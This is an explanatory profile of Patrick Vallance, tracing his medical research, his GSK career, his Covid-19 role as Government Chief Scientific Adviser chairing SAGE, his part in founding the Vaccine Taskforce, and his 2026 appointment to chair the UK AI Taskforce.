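# Patrick Vallance's path from science minister to chair of the UK AI Taskforce

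## Who Patrick Vallance is and what the Taskforce is

Patrick Vallance is a British doctor and former science minister who chairs the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. Prime Minister Andy Burnham appointed him on 24 July 2026, days after Vallance resigned as a minister. The Taskforce is a new unit at the centre of the UK government. Its purpose is to direct and carry out the government's strategy on artificial intelligence, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

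The Taskforce also leads on the adoption of existing AI tools in the public sector. It sits in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC), a new central office that combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. Its declared model is the Vaccine Taskforce, which Boris Johnson's government set up in April 2020 to secure Covid-19 vaccines. Before Burnham used that model, Keir Starmer's government had planned several similar taskforces by January 2026. Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, a government whip, said in a written answer republished on Parallel Parliament's page *Vaccine Taskforce* (2026) that they would clear obstacles to the Prime Minister's priorities and could hire quickly, while departmental ministers stayed accountable for their own policy areas.

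### Career

Vallance worked in medicine and the drug industry, then held two government posts before joining the Taskforce. Most of the dates below come from his evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Witness Statement of Sir Patrick Vallance* (2023), and the government's biography of him, *Lord Vallance*.

| Dates | Post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1995 | Senior lecturer in clinical pharmacology and consultant physician | St George's Hospital Medical School, London |
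| 1995–2006 | Professor; head of the Division of Medicine from 2002 | University College London (UCL) |
| May 2006–2012 | Head of drug discovery, later senior vice-president for medicines discovery and development | GSK (then GlaxoSmithKline) |
| January 2012–2017 | Head of research and development | GSK |
| April 2018–April 2023 | Government Chief Scientific Adviser (GCSA); also National Technology Adviser from 2020 | UK civil service |
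| July 2024–September 2025 | Minister for Science; life peer from 17 July 2024 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) |
| September 2025–July 2026 | Minister for Science, Innovation, Research and Nuclear | DSIT and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero |
| From 24 July 2026 | Chair | AI Taskforce; Oxford-Cambridge Growth Corridor |

Vallance said his last day as GCSA was 31 March 2023, but the official biography gives April. He resigned as minister on 20 July 2026, two days before the end date in the biography. Between the two government posts he continued to chair the trustees of the Natural History Museum and, from February 2024, advised the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation. His second post since July 2026 is with the Growth Corridor, a partnership of local government, businesses and universities between Oxford and Cambridge. He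 had been its ministerial champion while in office.

### From the clinic to GSK

Vallance qualified in medicine at St George's in 1984 and became a clinical pharmacologist, a doctor who studies how drugs act in the human body. His research was mainly on blood vessels. In 1980 Robert Furchgott and John Zawadzki had found that a large blood vessel would not relax once they removed its inner lining. The lining releases a substance, later identified as nitric oxide, that relaxes the muscle around it. From 1987 Vallance and his former teacher Joe Collier looked for the same effect in people and found it in veins on the back of the hand. Their team then showed that a continuous release of nitric oxide keeps human arteries widened.

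This mattered because researchers had usually attributed high blood pressure to something that tightened blood vessels. If the body constantly holds its vessels open, their failure to relax could also raise blood pressure. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Sir Patrick Vallance FRS FMedSci HonFREng* credits him as the first to show that nitric oxide controls blood pressure in humans.

At UCL, Vallance also publicly criticised the drug industry. He had attacked large companies for "funding studies more helpful to marketing than to advancing clinical care", according to BBC Radio 4's *Patrick Vallance on pharmaceuticals*, a programme about why he then joined one. Tadataka Yamada, GSK's head of research, offered him a job after a meeting of a GSK advisory board on which Vallance had sat for a couple of years. He resisted at first. In 2014 he told Life Science Leader, a trade magazine, that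 the day before he decided, he would have denied any intention of moving to industry. He changed his mind because at GSK he could follow molecules all the way to becoming medicines, whereas academic research only might lead to them.

The head of research at a drug company mostly chooses which projects to fund and which to stop, and does little research personally. Most candidate drugs fail, and a trial in thousands of patients costs far more than the laboratory work before it. Stopping a project too soon may lose a good medicine, while stopping it too late uses up money that another project needed. Nobody knows at the time which mistake they are making, so how the company organises these decisions matters a lot.

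Vallance wanted GSK to run fewer projects and to know more about how each drug worked in the body. In 2008 the company broke its six disease-area units into about 40 teams of 40 to 60 people, called Discovery Performance Units, each with its own mix of disciplines. The teams competed for budgets and faced a review after three years. Vallance told Life Science Leader that the company "had to reintroduce personal accountability and individual leadership."

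Accounts differ on who led this reform. *Patrick Vallance* (2015), a profile in the British medical journal BMJ, credits him. In the fuller account in Life Science Leader, chief executive Andrew Witty and research chairman Moncef Slaoui drove the change, and Vallance helped plan and implement it. The second account fits the dates better, because Vallance did not run all pharmaceutical research until 2012.

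*Incentives And Less Fear Of Failure*, from the industry publisher Citeline, reports that most of the units survived their first review and describes cash incentives and career support for their scientists. The high survival rate could mean that the units were good or that GSK found it hard to close them.

The results at the company level are also mixed. Civil Service Quarterly's *Sir Patrick Vallance* counts more than 14 new medicines that won approval while he headed research and development, for diseases including cancer, asthma and HIV. That is a respectable number, but drugs commonly take a decade or more to get from discovery to approval, so many of these projects must have begun before he took charge. In July 2017, while Vallance was still in the post, the new chief executive, Emma Walmsley, stopped more than 30 research programmes and made fixing the pharmaceutical business her top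 priority, as Citeline's *Walmsley Shakes Up GSK; Cuts More Than 30 Drug Development Programs* reported.

His successors kept working on the same problem. Tony Wood, who took over research in 2022, told BusinessLIVE (2023) that GSK now encouraged scientists to end failing projects months earlier and had simplified decisions on drugs in late trials. New managers tend to criticise their predecessors, and Wood did not name Vallance. Still, the cuts and the later changes suggest that GSK under Vallance was slower to stop projects than its next leaders wanted, even though he had set out to have fewer of them.

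### Adviser, minister and chair

Vallance has since held three kinds of government post, and the powers that go with them are quite different.

The GCSA is a civil servant who reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, and advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet on scientific issues as they arise. A document on the website of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) gives pandemics, AI and the climate crisis as examples. It attributes Vallance's unusually close involvement in the pandemic work to his background in medicine and industry, which a future GCSA may not share. His advice to ministers during Covid-19 made him widely known.

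No one person can be expert across that range. Vallance described the job as finding the people who are, bringing them together, testing their evidence and turning it into advice that a minister can use. He had a small staff for this: the Government Office for Science, which supports the GCSA, employed 74 people just before he arrived. He set himself four questions about any piece of advice:

- Is there enough evidence, and if not, how could the government get more?
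- Have the policymakers understood it, including the uncertainties?
- Is it in a form that helps them make policy, for instance as scenarios or options?
- Do they know how to use science afterwards, to update the advice and check whether the policy is working?

Ministers, who also hear from economists, lawyers and political advisers, make the decision, and departments carry it out. Vallance defended that boundary while he was GCSA, saying at an Oxford event that scientists who work with policymakers should "stay in their tramlines", as reported in Research Professional News' *Chief scientific adviser says science advice often gets “muddled up” with policymaking*.

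An adviser can still change a lot by persuasion. In 2019 Vallance's office and the Treasury published a review of science in government with 15 recommendations. He was concerned that in 2018 only 10% of entrants to the Fast Stream, the civil service's scheme for future leaders, had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. By 2023 the agreed target was 50%. He also encouraged every department to appoint its own chief scientific adviser, usually someone from a university or industry on a fixed term. Mark Sedwill, a former Cabinet Secretary, called these advisers "licensed dissidents", and their job includes challenging their departments, according to the official *Guidance for government chief scientific advisers and their officials*.

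Ministers give up that licence in exchange for the power to decide. By convention, they defend the government's decisions in public, whatever they argued in private. The Prime Minister chooses them from the two Houses of Parliament, and since Vallance belonged to neither, he became a life peer twelve days after his appointment. Ministers' authority comes from the Prime Minister's powers and from some statutes. They are responsible for what their departments do and must account for it to Parliament. For example, *Corrected oral evidence* (2026) records Vallance's appearance before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 3 March 2026, alongside Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State who headed his department, and Emran Mian, its most senior official. As a minister of state, Vallance ranked below Kendall, which also limited his power to decide within the department.

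Rishi Sunak's government created the department, DSIT, in February 2023 to bring science, technology and digital policy together, and Burnham's government abolished it in July 2026. Vallance had left shortly before the announcement, according to UKTN's *Vallance appointed chair of new PM's AI taskforce* (2026). Science and innovation passed to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), under Jonathan Reynolds. Most public money for research reaches universities and institutes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), an agency that includes the research councils for the various fields. DSIT set UKRI's overall budget and priorities, and UKRI chose the projects.

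Governments usually fill posts like taskforce chair, whose holder is neither an official nor a minister, by direct ministerial appointment. A minister picks someone for a particular task, generally without open competition. *How can ministers bring external support into departments?*, from the think tank Institute for Government, gives the example of Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce from 2020. The Cabinet Office credited Vallance with "leadership" of that taskforce when it announced his new job, but Bingham was its chair. An earlier appointee of this sort in AI was Matt Clifford, whom a December 2025 list in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* names as the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, for one day a week.

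Under the government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), these appointees are not civil servants, and nobody may delegate executive authority to them. They can advise ministers and officials and may influence their decisions, but a senior civil servant holds the budget and manages any staff. The post normally lasts less than 18 months and can be extended once, for up to the same length. The minister who made the appointment can end it at any time and answers to Parliament for it.

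The Cabinet Office did not say in its announcement whether Vallance's chairmanship is a direct ministerial appointment. The role fits that description, but the exact terms could differ. Other people hold the formal positions in the Taskforce. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ollie Ilott runs it as an official. Ilott is a director general, the civil service rank below permanent secretary. Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister.

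The OPMC also took over the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack. AISI is older than the Taskforce. Sunak's government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it was part of DSIT until the department closed.

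## Chief scientific adviser during Covid-19: how the advice was made

Emergency advice became most of the GCSA's job during Covid-19. From January 2020 Vallance chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gives UK ministers scientific advice in a crisis. His co-chair was Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England and a specialist in infectious diseases. SAGE met 105 times by February 2022 and drew on more than 350 scientists, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). This volume of Baroness Hallett's report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which she chairs, explains how SAGE produced its advice. SAGE was not designed for such a long crisis. The earlier emergencies of Vallance's term, such as a Novichok poisoning and a reservoir dam at risk of collapse, were much shorter.

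### From question to briefing

Advice usually began with a question from government. These questions came at first from the secretariat of COBR, the emergency committee where ministers meet, and then, from May 2020, from a Covid-19 unit in the Cabinet Office. Vallance said that officials often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and other scientists received requests too vague to answer. Some departments skipped SAGE and went straight to its subgroups, which then had more work than they could do.

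Specialist groups did the analysis. SPI-M-O, the modelling group, compared results from teams at several universities, including Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Other groups covered human behaviour and new respiratory viruses. Epidemic models are simplifications, and most assume that people's behaviour stays constant unless the government intervenes. They also need data, and in February 2020 the modellers struggled to get usable figures on intensive-care beds from the NHS. Vallance spent part of that month trying to obtain them.

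Disagreement could be lost at this stage, because it depended on who was in the group. Vallance and Whitty chose the first SAGE participants with its secretariat, and Vallance later accepted that they tended to pick people they knew. Leon Danon, a modeller at Bristol, told the Inquiry that researchers from Imperial and the London School dominated SPI-M-O and that this made its advice less robust. John Edmunds, one of the London School's modellers, said the group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because he was not sure they were politically acceptable.

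SAGE then discussed the evidence. Departmental officials could attend as observers and ask questions, but they did not join the debate. Afterwards the secretariat wrote minutes in the form of a consensus statement and, once the co-chairs had approved them, sent them round government. The consensus was meant to be a central view of the evidence, with the uncertainty around it, rather than a compromise between camps. A 2010 review of the response to swine flu had recommended a single statement of this kind. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching consensus took two days at most.

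The most information was lost in the minutes, where the secretariat left out minority opinions and only occasionally attached confidence ratings to findings. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE should have marked high and low confidence from the beginning. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh who sat on SPI-M-O, argued that a single view gave ministers too few options and steered them towards one policy.

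Whitty replied that ministers did not depend on the minutes alone, since he and Vallance described the range of opinion when they briefed the Prime Minister, and the observers had heard the debate. But a spoken briefing only helps the people in the room, and Hallett was not sure that observers felt able to challenge the written version. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, made a better case. He thought a Prime Minister who received several opinions would ask which one to believe, and policy would then rest on one person's judgement. That is a good reason for one central statement, but not for leaving out how sure the committee was. Hallett judged the consensus method effective on balance and asked for future minutes to include confidence levels and the reasons for any uncertainty.

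The last step was the briefing in Downing Street, where Vallance spent much less time than his television appearances suggested. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he might spend 45 minutes there in a morning and not return until the next day, and that ministers held other meetings without him (transcript, *20 November 2023*, 2023). The scientists also received little feedback. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural group, said its advice often seemed to vanish into "a black hole".

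### March 2020

In early March the government planned to slow the epidemic and keep its peak within NHS capacity. Vallance said the scientists asked several times how many infections or deaths ministers would accept, and that nobody would give a number. He conceded that this was a very hard question for a politician. Many SAGE members also believed that suppressing the virus completely would only lead to a second wave later in the year, according to a 2021 report by MPs that The Independent summarised.

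On 13 March, Vallance spoke on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme of building up "some kind of herd immunity", the protection a population gains once enough people are immune. Many listeners concluded that the government wanted people to catch the virus. He later told the Inquiry that he had been trying to explain how epidemics slow down and stop, and "did so in a rather poor way" (The Irish Times, *Former scientific advisor Patrick Vallance regrets using term 'herd immunity'*, 2023).

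His explanation is plausible but incomplete. He had said at a press conference the day before that it was neither possible nor desirable to stop everybody getting the virus, because some immunity would help later. The MPs found that the policy "amounted in practice" to accepting herd immunity by infection as inevitable, whether or not anyone had made it a goal. There was no vaccine and there were too few tests, so a plan to let a controlled wave pass through the country meant that many people would become immune by falling ill.

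SAGE met on the same day as the interview. Data were reaching the modellers five to seven days late, so the country had more cases than they had thought. The Inquiry holds two versions of the minutes, *Fifteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 13th March 2020* (2020). In one version, the UK "may therefore be further ahead" on the epidemic curve, and in the other, "we are further ahead". It is not clear which came first, but a minister could easily read more urgency into the more definite wording.

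Both versions put the UK on broadly the same trajectory as before. This matters because being further along a curve is a different problem from being on a steeper one. If cases double every *d* days, they multiply by 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* days. In fourteen days, cases double 2.8 times if the doubling time is five days and almost 4.7 times if it is three.

| Doubling time | Growth in 7 days | Growth in 14 days |
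|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 5 days | 2.6-fold | 7-fold |
| 3 days | 5-fold | 25-fold |

A thousand cases would become about 7,000 in two weeks if they doubled every five days, and about 25,000 if they doubled every three. A government that has planned for cases to double every five days will run out of hospital beds well before it expects to if they are doubling every three.

SAGE was slow to revise its estimate of the doubling time. On 18 March it still considered five to seven days reasonable, according to *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020). Two days later the modellers estimated that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to five days. SPI-M-O's *Consensus view on Covid-19* (2020) warned that London would very likely run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month even if the government acted that day, because new measures would take two to three weeks to affect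 admissions. Given the same delay, the admissions of 20 March reflected infections from around the start of the month, so the virus had probably been spreading at the faster rate for some time. On 27 March Michael Gove, a Cabinet minister, publicly gave a figure of three to four days. This surprised the ITV journalist Peston, as he wrote in *Has Boris Johnson moved fast enough to suppress coronavirus outbreak* (2020).

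Vallance dated the alarm earlier, telling the Inquiry that information on 13 March "unambiguously showed" an epidemic that was bigger, more widespread and moving faster than expected. A complaint to the Inquiry from the blog julesandjames (2023) said that his evidence on the doubling time did not match the documents. The complaint looks justified on the speed of growth because, according to the minutes, the faster estimate arrived about a week after the date he gave. The record supports him better on urgency. By 16 March SAGE had changed its advice and wanted more social distancing "as soon as possible", partly because of new figures on critical-care capacity (*Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19), 16th March 2020*, 2020).

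On Sunday 15 March, Vallance also told a meeting with ministers that the country needed much stricter measures at once. He later heard that the Cabinet Secretary and Chris Wormald, the top official at the health department, were "incandescent". Wormald told him the objection was that he had raised it in the meeting without going through the proper process. Vallance still thinks he was right to speak. The next day, Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact. Vallance suggested locking down London as well, but ministers rejected the idea. The legal lockdown of the whole country followed on 23 March.

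Vallance and Whitty did not fully agree in these weeks. Jeremy Farrar, a SAGE member, wrote in his memoir of a "palpable tension" between them, and Vallance called Whitty "a delayer" in his private notes. Whitty worried that restrictions would do harm through missed medical care, loneliness and poverty. Vallance told the Inquiry that this was a legitimate concern for a Chief Medical Officer and that Whitty was sometimes right, but that they should have acted sooner in March. Whitty also told the Inquiry that the first response was too slow.

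Vallance thinks the government could have acted about a week sooner. He believes that ministers accepted the need for a lockdown in principle on the weekend of 14 and 15 March, then took too long to carry it out. He finds it hard to imagine the decision coming more than a few days before that weekend. In his view, the scientists had spent February studying ways to reduce contact, but there was no plan to put them into practice quickly. He said the scientists' own mistake was to believe that they could tell exactly when to start.

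The Inquiry was harsher on the government. Hallett summed up the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late", and found that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what those governments did and failed to do, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). She rejected the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March was a mistake. According to NEN's *COVID verdict*, the governments had clear advice to impose it, and without it the growth in infections would have led to an unacceptable number of deaths.

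Her report also cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have meant 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave, according to Fosse 107's *All four UK governments failed to appreciate scale of COVID pandemic threat*. It is hard to dispute that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths, since a week of unchecked growth at these rates multiplies infections by between 2.6 and 5. The exact number is much less certain, because people had already begun to cut their contacts after 16 March, which slowed growth that week, and the estimate depends on assumptions about how they would have behaved under an earlier order.

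### Autumn 2020

By summer the scientists had more data, but ministers were less keen to consult them. In August the government subsidised restaurant meals through the Eat Out to Help Out scheme. Vallance said he learned of it only when the Treasury announced it, and that SAGE would have advised that it was likely to spread the virus. Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, told the Inquiry that he did not recall either adviser raising concerns in ministerial discussions. Both accounts could be true, but Vallance replied that the advisers had repeatedly warned about the combined effect of reopening, and that he would be very surprised if any minister had missed the risk.

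Infections rose quickly in September. On the 17th, SAGE estimated that R, the average number of people each infected person infects, was between 1.1 and 1.4, and warned that without intervention the epidemic could overwhelm the NHS, according to *SAGE 57 minutes* (2020). On the 20th, Johnson heard from scientists who disagreed. Edmunds argued for a fast and large response and showed that waiting would lead to far more cases. Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, both of Oxford, opposed that view, and Anders Tegnell described Sweden's approach. In *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (2023), Johnson said he respected Edmunds but had always placed him at the "gloomier end of the spectrum". He wanted to give the recent six-person limit on gatherings a chance to work.

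The next day Vallance and Whitty addressed the country on television. Vallance showed a chart in which daily cases reached about 50,000 by 13 October, and told viewers it was not a prediction. The chart started from roughly 3,100 confirmed cases on 15 September and assumed that cases would double every seven days. Four doublings multiply the starting figure by 16, to just under 50,000.

The UK reported about 17,000 cases on 13 October, which corresponds to a doubling about every 11 days. A doubling time of seven days was at the fast end of the evidence. SAGE met on the day of the broadcast and concluded that the doubling time "could currently be as short as 7 days" (*SAGE 58 minutes*, 2020). The top of SAGE's estimate of R four days earlier was 1.4, which implies a doubling time of about 10 to 12 days if one infection leads to the next after five or six days. But estimates of R lag behind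 events, so the advisers had some reason to fear faster growth.

The chart assumed that growth would continue unchecked, but new restrictions began soon after the broadcast. The outcome alone does not show how much of the gap between projected and actual cases came from the restrictions and how much from a pessimistic starting assumption. Vallance had also said that 50,000 cases a day could lead to more than 200 deaths a day by mid-November. By then, deaths averaged around 400 a day. The chart was too high on cases and too low on deaths, which suggests that it was a weak guide to the scale of the epidemic but not that it exaggerated the danger.

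At the same meeting, SAGE drew up a shortlist of measures for ministers to consider immediately. The first was a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections back to a low level, and the list also included advice to work from home. SAGE thought no single measure was likely to be enough. The government advised people to work from home and made pubs close early, but rejected the circuit-breaker.

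The Treasury had strongly opposed the proposed lockdown. A briefing for Sunak called the likely economic effect "catastrophic" and advised him to push back. Hallett points out that the briefing did not analyse what would happen to the economy without a lockdown. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that there were too many unknowns to model the overall cost of a lockdown, and the Treasury did not think it could construct a suitable comparison. The difficulty was real, but epidemiologists also faced large unknowns and still gave ministers estimates. Ministers therefore had modelled infection numbers but no model of the economic cost they were weighing against them.

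When the government published the SAGE minutes on 12 October, the minister Robert Jenrick said it had taken "robust action" that balanced the effect on the economy, as BBC News' *Covid* reported. One scientist outside government, whose reaction was collected by the Science Media Centre, a press office for scientists, accepted that a circuit-breaker would have at least a short-term effect but thought it needed more consideration. Angela McLean, who advised the defence ministry and later succeeded Vallance as GCSA, called that September the "worst moment of the pandemic" because ministers did not act, according to *Boris Johnson went blank when scientists repeatedly called for circuit-breaker, inquiry told*. The Inquiry concluded that Johnson should have ordered a circuit-breaker, according to the executive summary republished in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025).

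When Johnson announced a second lockdown for England on 31 October, Vallance again presented charts, which drew stronger criticism than the one in September. One chart showed scenarios from several modelling groups, the highest of which reached about 4,000 deaths a day in December. That scenario used assumptions that were several weeks old, and actual deaths were already lower than it projected. The Office for Statistics Regulation criticised the government for not publishing the information behind its figures in time. Officials also had to lower the top of the range on a separate chart of projected deaths. Vallance told MPs on 3 November that he had presented the 4,000 figure as an older scenario, and that he regretted it if this had not been clear.

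A forecast estimates what will happen, while a scenario works out what would happen under stated assumptions. The autumn scenarios described a reasonable worst case, the worst that could realistically happen if the government took no countermeasures. Whitty told the Inquiry that the advisers had not presented scenarios as predictions and that people had often misread them. Hallett agreed that ministers and others confused the two, but she found that the government had used these scenarios in its public case for the lockdown. Viewers shown a worst case as the Prime Minister announces a lockdown will reasonably take it as the reason for the lockdown. The modellers then took the blame when deaths stayed below the levels in the scenarios.

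### The evening notes

Much of what is known about the mood of these meetings comes from notes Vallance wrote at home. He began them to protect his mental health, spent a few minutes on them late in the evening, and put them in a drawer. He told the Inquiry he never meant to publish them, and he handed over the full set when it asked. The notes on the first months of 2020 are weaker evidence than the rest, because he wrote them looking back, in about March. He also warned that he sometimes disagreed with what he had written two days earlier.

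Vallance criticised Johnson harshly in his notes. In May 2020 he found Johnson "clearly bamboozled" by the modelling on schools, and in July he wrote that Johnson "just couldn't get" the idea of doubling times, which the case for acting early depends on. In September Johnson asked whether the epidemic was "a mirage" and whether the curves would follow the same pattern whatever the government did.

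Vallance was milder in the witness box, where he said Johnson had given up science at 15 and found some concepts difficult, but was very keen to hear scientific advice and may sometimes have feigned misunderstanding to test people. He recalled a call with other European science advisers, who all laughed when one of them said their country's leader had enormous problems with exponential curves. Johnson told the Inquiry that Vallance and Whitty "did an excellent job" of presenting the science to politicians.

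Other entries describe pressure to change the advice. In the summer of 2020 Vallance wrote that Downing Street was pushing hard to lift restrictions and wanted "the science altered". Another entry has Sunak telling an economics meeting that the task was "handling the scientists, not handling the virus", though it is unclear from the entry whether Vallance heard this himself. Vallance told the Inquiry that politicians had certainly tried to manage the advisers but that nobody got them to change their advice. He refused when Matt Hancock, the health secretary, asked him to change something. He also said that Hancock often made claims he could not back up, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

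### The lessons Vallance drew

His main lesson was that "you need to go early", as he told the Inquiry, because nobody can measure an epidemic well enough to choose the perfect day. September 2020 seems to have troubled him more than March. By then the government knew how dangerous the virus was and that restrictions worked, yet it waited until infections and deaths were far higher than they had been before the first lockdown. Going early can also do harm, as Whitty kept reminding him, because a government that acts before it is sure will sometimes impose real harm to prevent something that would not have happened.

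He also changed his mind about "following the science", a phrase that appeared in some form at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. He first welcomed it because it meant ministers were listening. He later came to think it damaging, because scientists rarely have one settled view and ministers must weigh other evidence too. He agreed that politicians had sometimes wanted to "slightly hide behind" the scientists. Hallett found that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions and may have contributed to the abuse of scientists.

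She was much less critical of the scientists' own work, concluding that SAGE had provided high-quality advice under intense pressure and needed no fundamental change, although she wanted a wider pool of experts and clearer questions from government. A closing submission on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's website had argued that nobody had offered a convincing alternative to SAGE and that many of its critics misunderstood its role. The government had no equivalent body for economics, so science was the only advice the public could see in any detail.

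By custom, the UK government released SAGE minutes only after an emergency had ended. Vallance started the process that changed this, and the Cabinet Office approved it. The government published the first papers on 20 March 2020, the names of participants on 4 May and the minutes on 29 May. By the end of April 2021 it had published 684 SAGE papers and minutes, according to its *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. Vallance later said that publication should have begun at the start.

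Vallance recorded that publishing SAGE's advice made parts of government reluctant to ask for it. In June 2020 he noted that the education department did not want to ask SAGE about schools because the answer would become public, and in October he heard that the Cabinet Office had grown cautious for the same reason. He was angry when members of the behavioural group commented on policy in the press, because departments then became wary of sharing papers with the group. His rule was that scientists should speak freely about their own field but stay out of policy and keep the committee's discussions private.

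Counsel to the Inquiry put it to Vallance that a minister who expects SAGE to dislike a policy has a good reason not to ask about it. Vallance said he did not know the answer, but he thought it would help to publish evidence rather than advice, which would leave ministers free to decide differently. He suggested doing this routinely in normal times until departments got used to it. He added that the education department did eventually bring its questions to SAGE. Hallett recommended that in future emergencies governments publish their economic and social advice as well as the science, unless there is a good reason not to.

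## The Vaccine Taskforce: how it worked and what Vallance did in it

While Vallance was chairing SAGE, he also worked on vaccines, which was not part of a GCSA's job. He proposed the Vaccine Taskforce and got it started, but Kate Bingham chaired it in the months when it chose and bought most of the vaccines, and the NHS gave the injections. The Cabinet Office was therefore only partly right when it praised his leadership of the taskforce and credited him with "delivering the UK's vaccination programme".

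### How it began

Vallance emailed Jeremy Farrar, then head of the research charity Wellcome, about using mRNA vaccines as early as 22 January 2020, according to the *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (2025). An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make a harmless piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise the virus. Scientists can design one quickly, but no regulator had yet approved any. Within days Vallance had the main public and charitable research funders meeting regularly. In March he and Whitty obtained a £30 million fund, part of which went to the vaccine team at the University of Oxford, according to DSIT's *Opening Statement on Behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

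The health department had led the work on vaccines until then, but it was struggling with the rest of the pandemic. Vallance argued that the work needed its own team. For a known disease, the government mostly has to buy a vaccine and distribute it, but for Covid-19 someone also had to help invent one and find factories to make it.

On 21 March Steve Bates, head of the BioIndustry Association, asked Vallance whether an industry taskforce on manufacturing could work with central government. Three days later Vallance told Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief adviser, on WhatsApp that he wanted to set up a vaccine taskforce and that "It can't all just sit in DHSC", the health department. Cummings promised his support. By the next day the Cabinet Secretary had agreed that the business department would lead, and Alexandra Jones, its director for science, began building the unit.

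Jones calls the unit Vallance's idea. Counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) agreed that Vallance "must be permitted to take credit for this", while noting that Bates had asked first. But Bates's request was about manufacturing, and by then Vallance had spent two months on the wider problem. Vallance was also the one who could get a decision from Downing Street and the Treasury within days.

The unit started as two boards. Jones ran one made up of officials, and Vallance chaired the other, whose members came from industry, universities and the medicines regulator. They based the design partly on principles for running "missions" from Vallance's 2019 review of science in government. Alok Sharma, the business secretary, announced the unit on 17 April. Vallance spent these weeks building links with Oxford, AstraZeneca, Moderna and Pfizer. By the end of April AstraZeneca had agreed to develop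 and make Oxford's vaccine, and to supply it to the UK if it worked.

This first version of the unit had little power to act. One expert adviser told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the group Vallance had assembled seemed at risk of talking without acting. Bingham, a biotechnology investor who sat on his board, wrote to him on 25 April that universities were negotiating contracts separately, without manufacturing specialists. She suggested a central body to negotiate for them. Vallance agreed, partly because some universities were considering partners who would make the vaccine abroad, where the host government could block its export.

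Boris Johnson chose Bingham as chair on 5 May, without an open competition, and she formally started on 16 May. She had known Vallance since 2006, when he was at GSK, and consulted him before accepting. From then on he gave advice when the unit asked. His expert board held its last regular meeting on 3 July, and several of its members went to work for Bingham. His leading role had lasted less than two months. Jones could not say whether the unit would have existed under a GCSA who lacked Vallance's background in medicine and industry.

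### Who ran it and who could spend

Bingham accepted the job on conditions, including a direct line to the Prime Minister and a six-month term. In her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, she said she did not deal with Johnson very much. She sent him occasional messages about progress and spoke to Sharma most weeks. The direct line probably helped her mainly by showing the rest of Whitehall that she had Johnson's support.

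Bingham set the strategy and recruited the industry experts. Nick Elliott, a former army officer who came from the Ministry of Defence, built the civil service side and answered to the business department's most senior official for the unit's performance. Clive Dix, Bingham's deputy, led the choice of vaccines, and Ian McCubbin led on manufacturing. Madelaine McTernan, a civil servant and former investment banker, was responsible for the contracts. This leadership group met three mornings a week.

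By December 2020 the unit had the equivalent of 202 full-time staff, 80 of them from outside the civil service, according to *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) by the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament. Hiring from industry created a risk of conflicts of interest, and 38 people in the unit had declared at least one. Bingham gave up several board seats, and her firm agreed not to invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies while she was chair.

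On paper, the Vaccine Taskforce had three goals. The first, as DSIT describes it, was to get a vaccine to the relevant part of the population by the end of 2020 if possible. Johnson also asked for fair distribution around the world and better preparation for future pandemics. Former officials and ministers often praise the unit for having a single goal, meaning the first. That goal had a date and an obvious test of success, so it took priority when time was short. The unit did less well at long-term resilience, which was much harder to measure.

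Bingham could not spend public money herself. A large purchase went through these steps:

1. Dix's experts assessed a vaccine and outlined a deal with the company.
2. McTernan negotiated the contract while Elliott's staff wrote the business case, which often ran to more than 100 pages.
3. The business department's investment committee reviewed the case in seven to nine days instead of the usual four weeks, and its most senior official approved it.
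4. Four ministers, from the business and health departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, met at short notice and made the decision together.

The Treasury also let a panel of officials consider investments of up to £150 million, compared with the department's earlier limit of £70 million. By 8 December the ministers had met six times and approved every vaccine contract. The process kept the existing checks and saved time mainly by shortening the wait for approval and putting everyone who could object in one meeting.

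Bingham thought this part worked well but criticised much else. She complained that the standard business case had no section on the science. The Treasury took until September to approve the unit's overall budget of £5.2 billion, although she accepted that this did not delay the work. Officials had estimated the economic benefit at between £11 billion and £231 billion. Even the lowest figure was about twice the budget, which was a good reason to go ahead, but the range was too wide to work out how much to pay for a particular vaccine.

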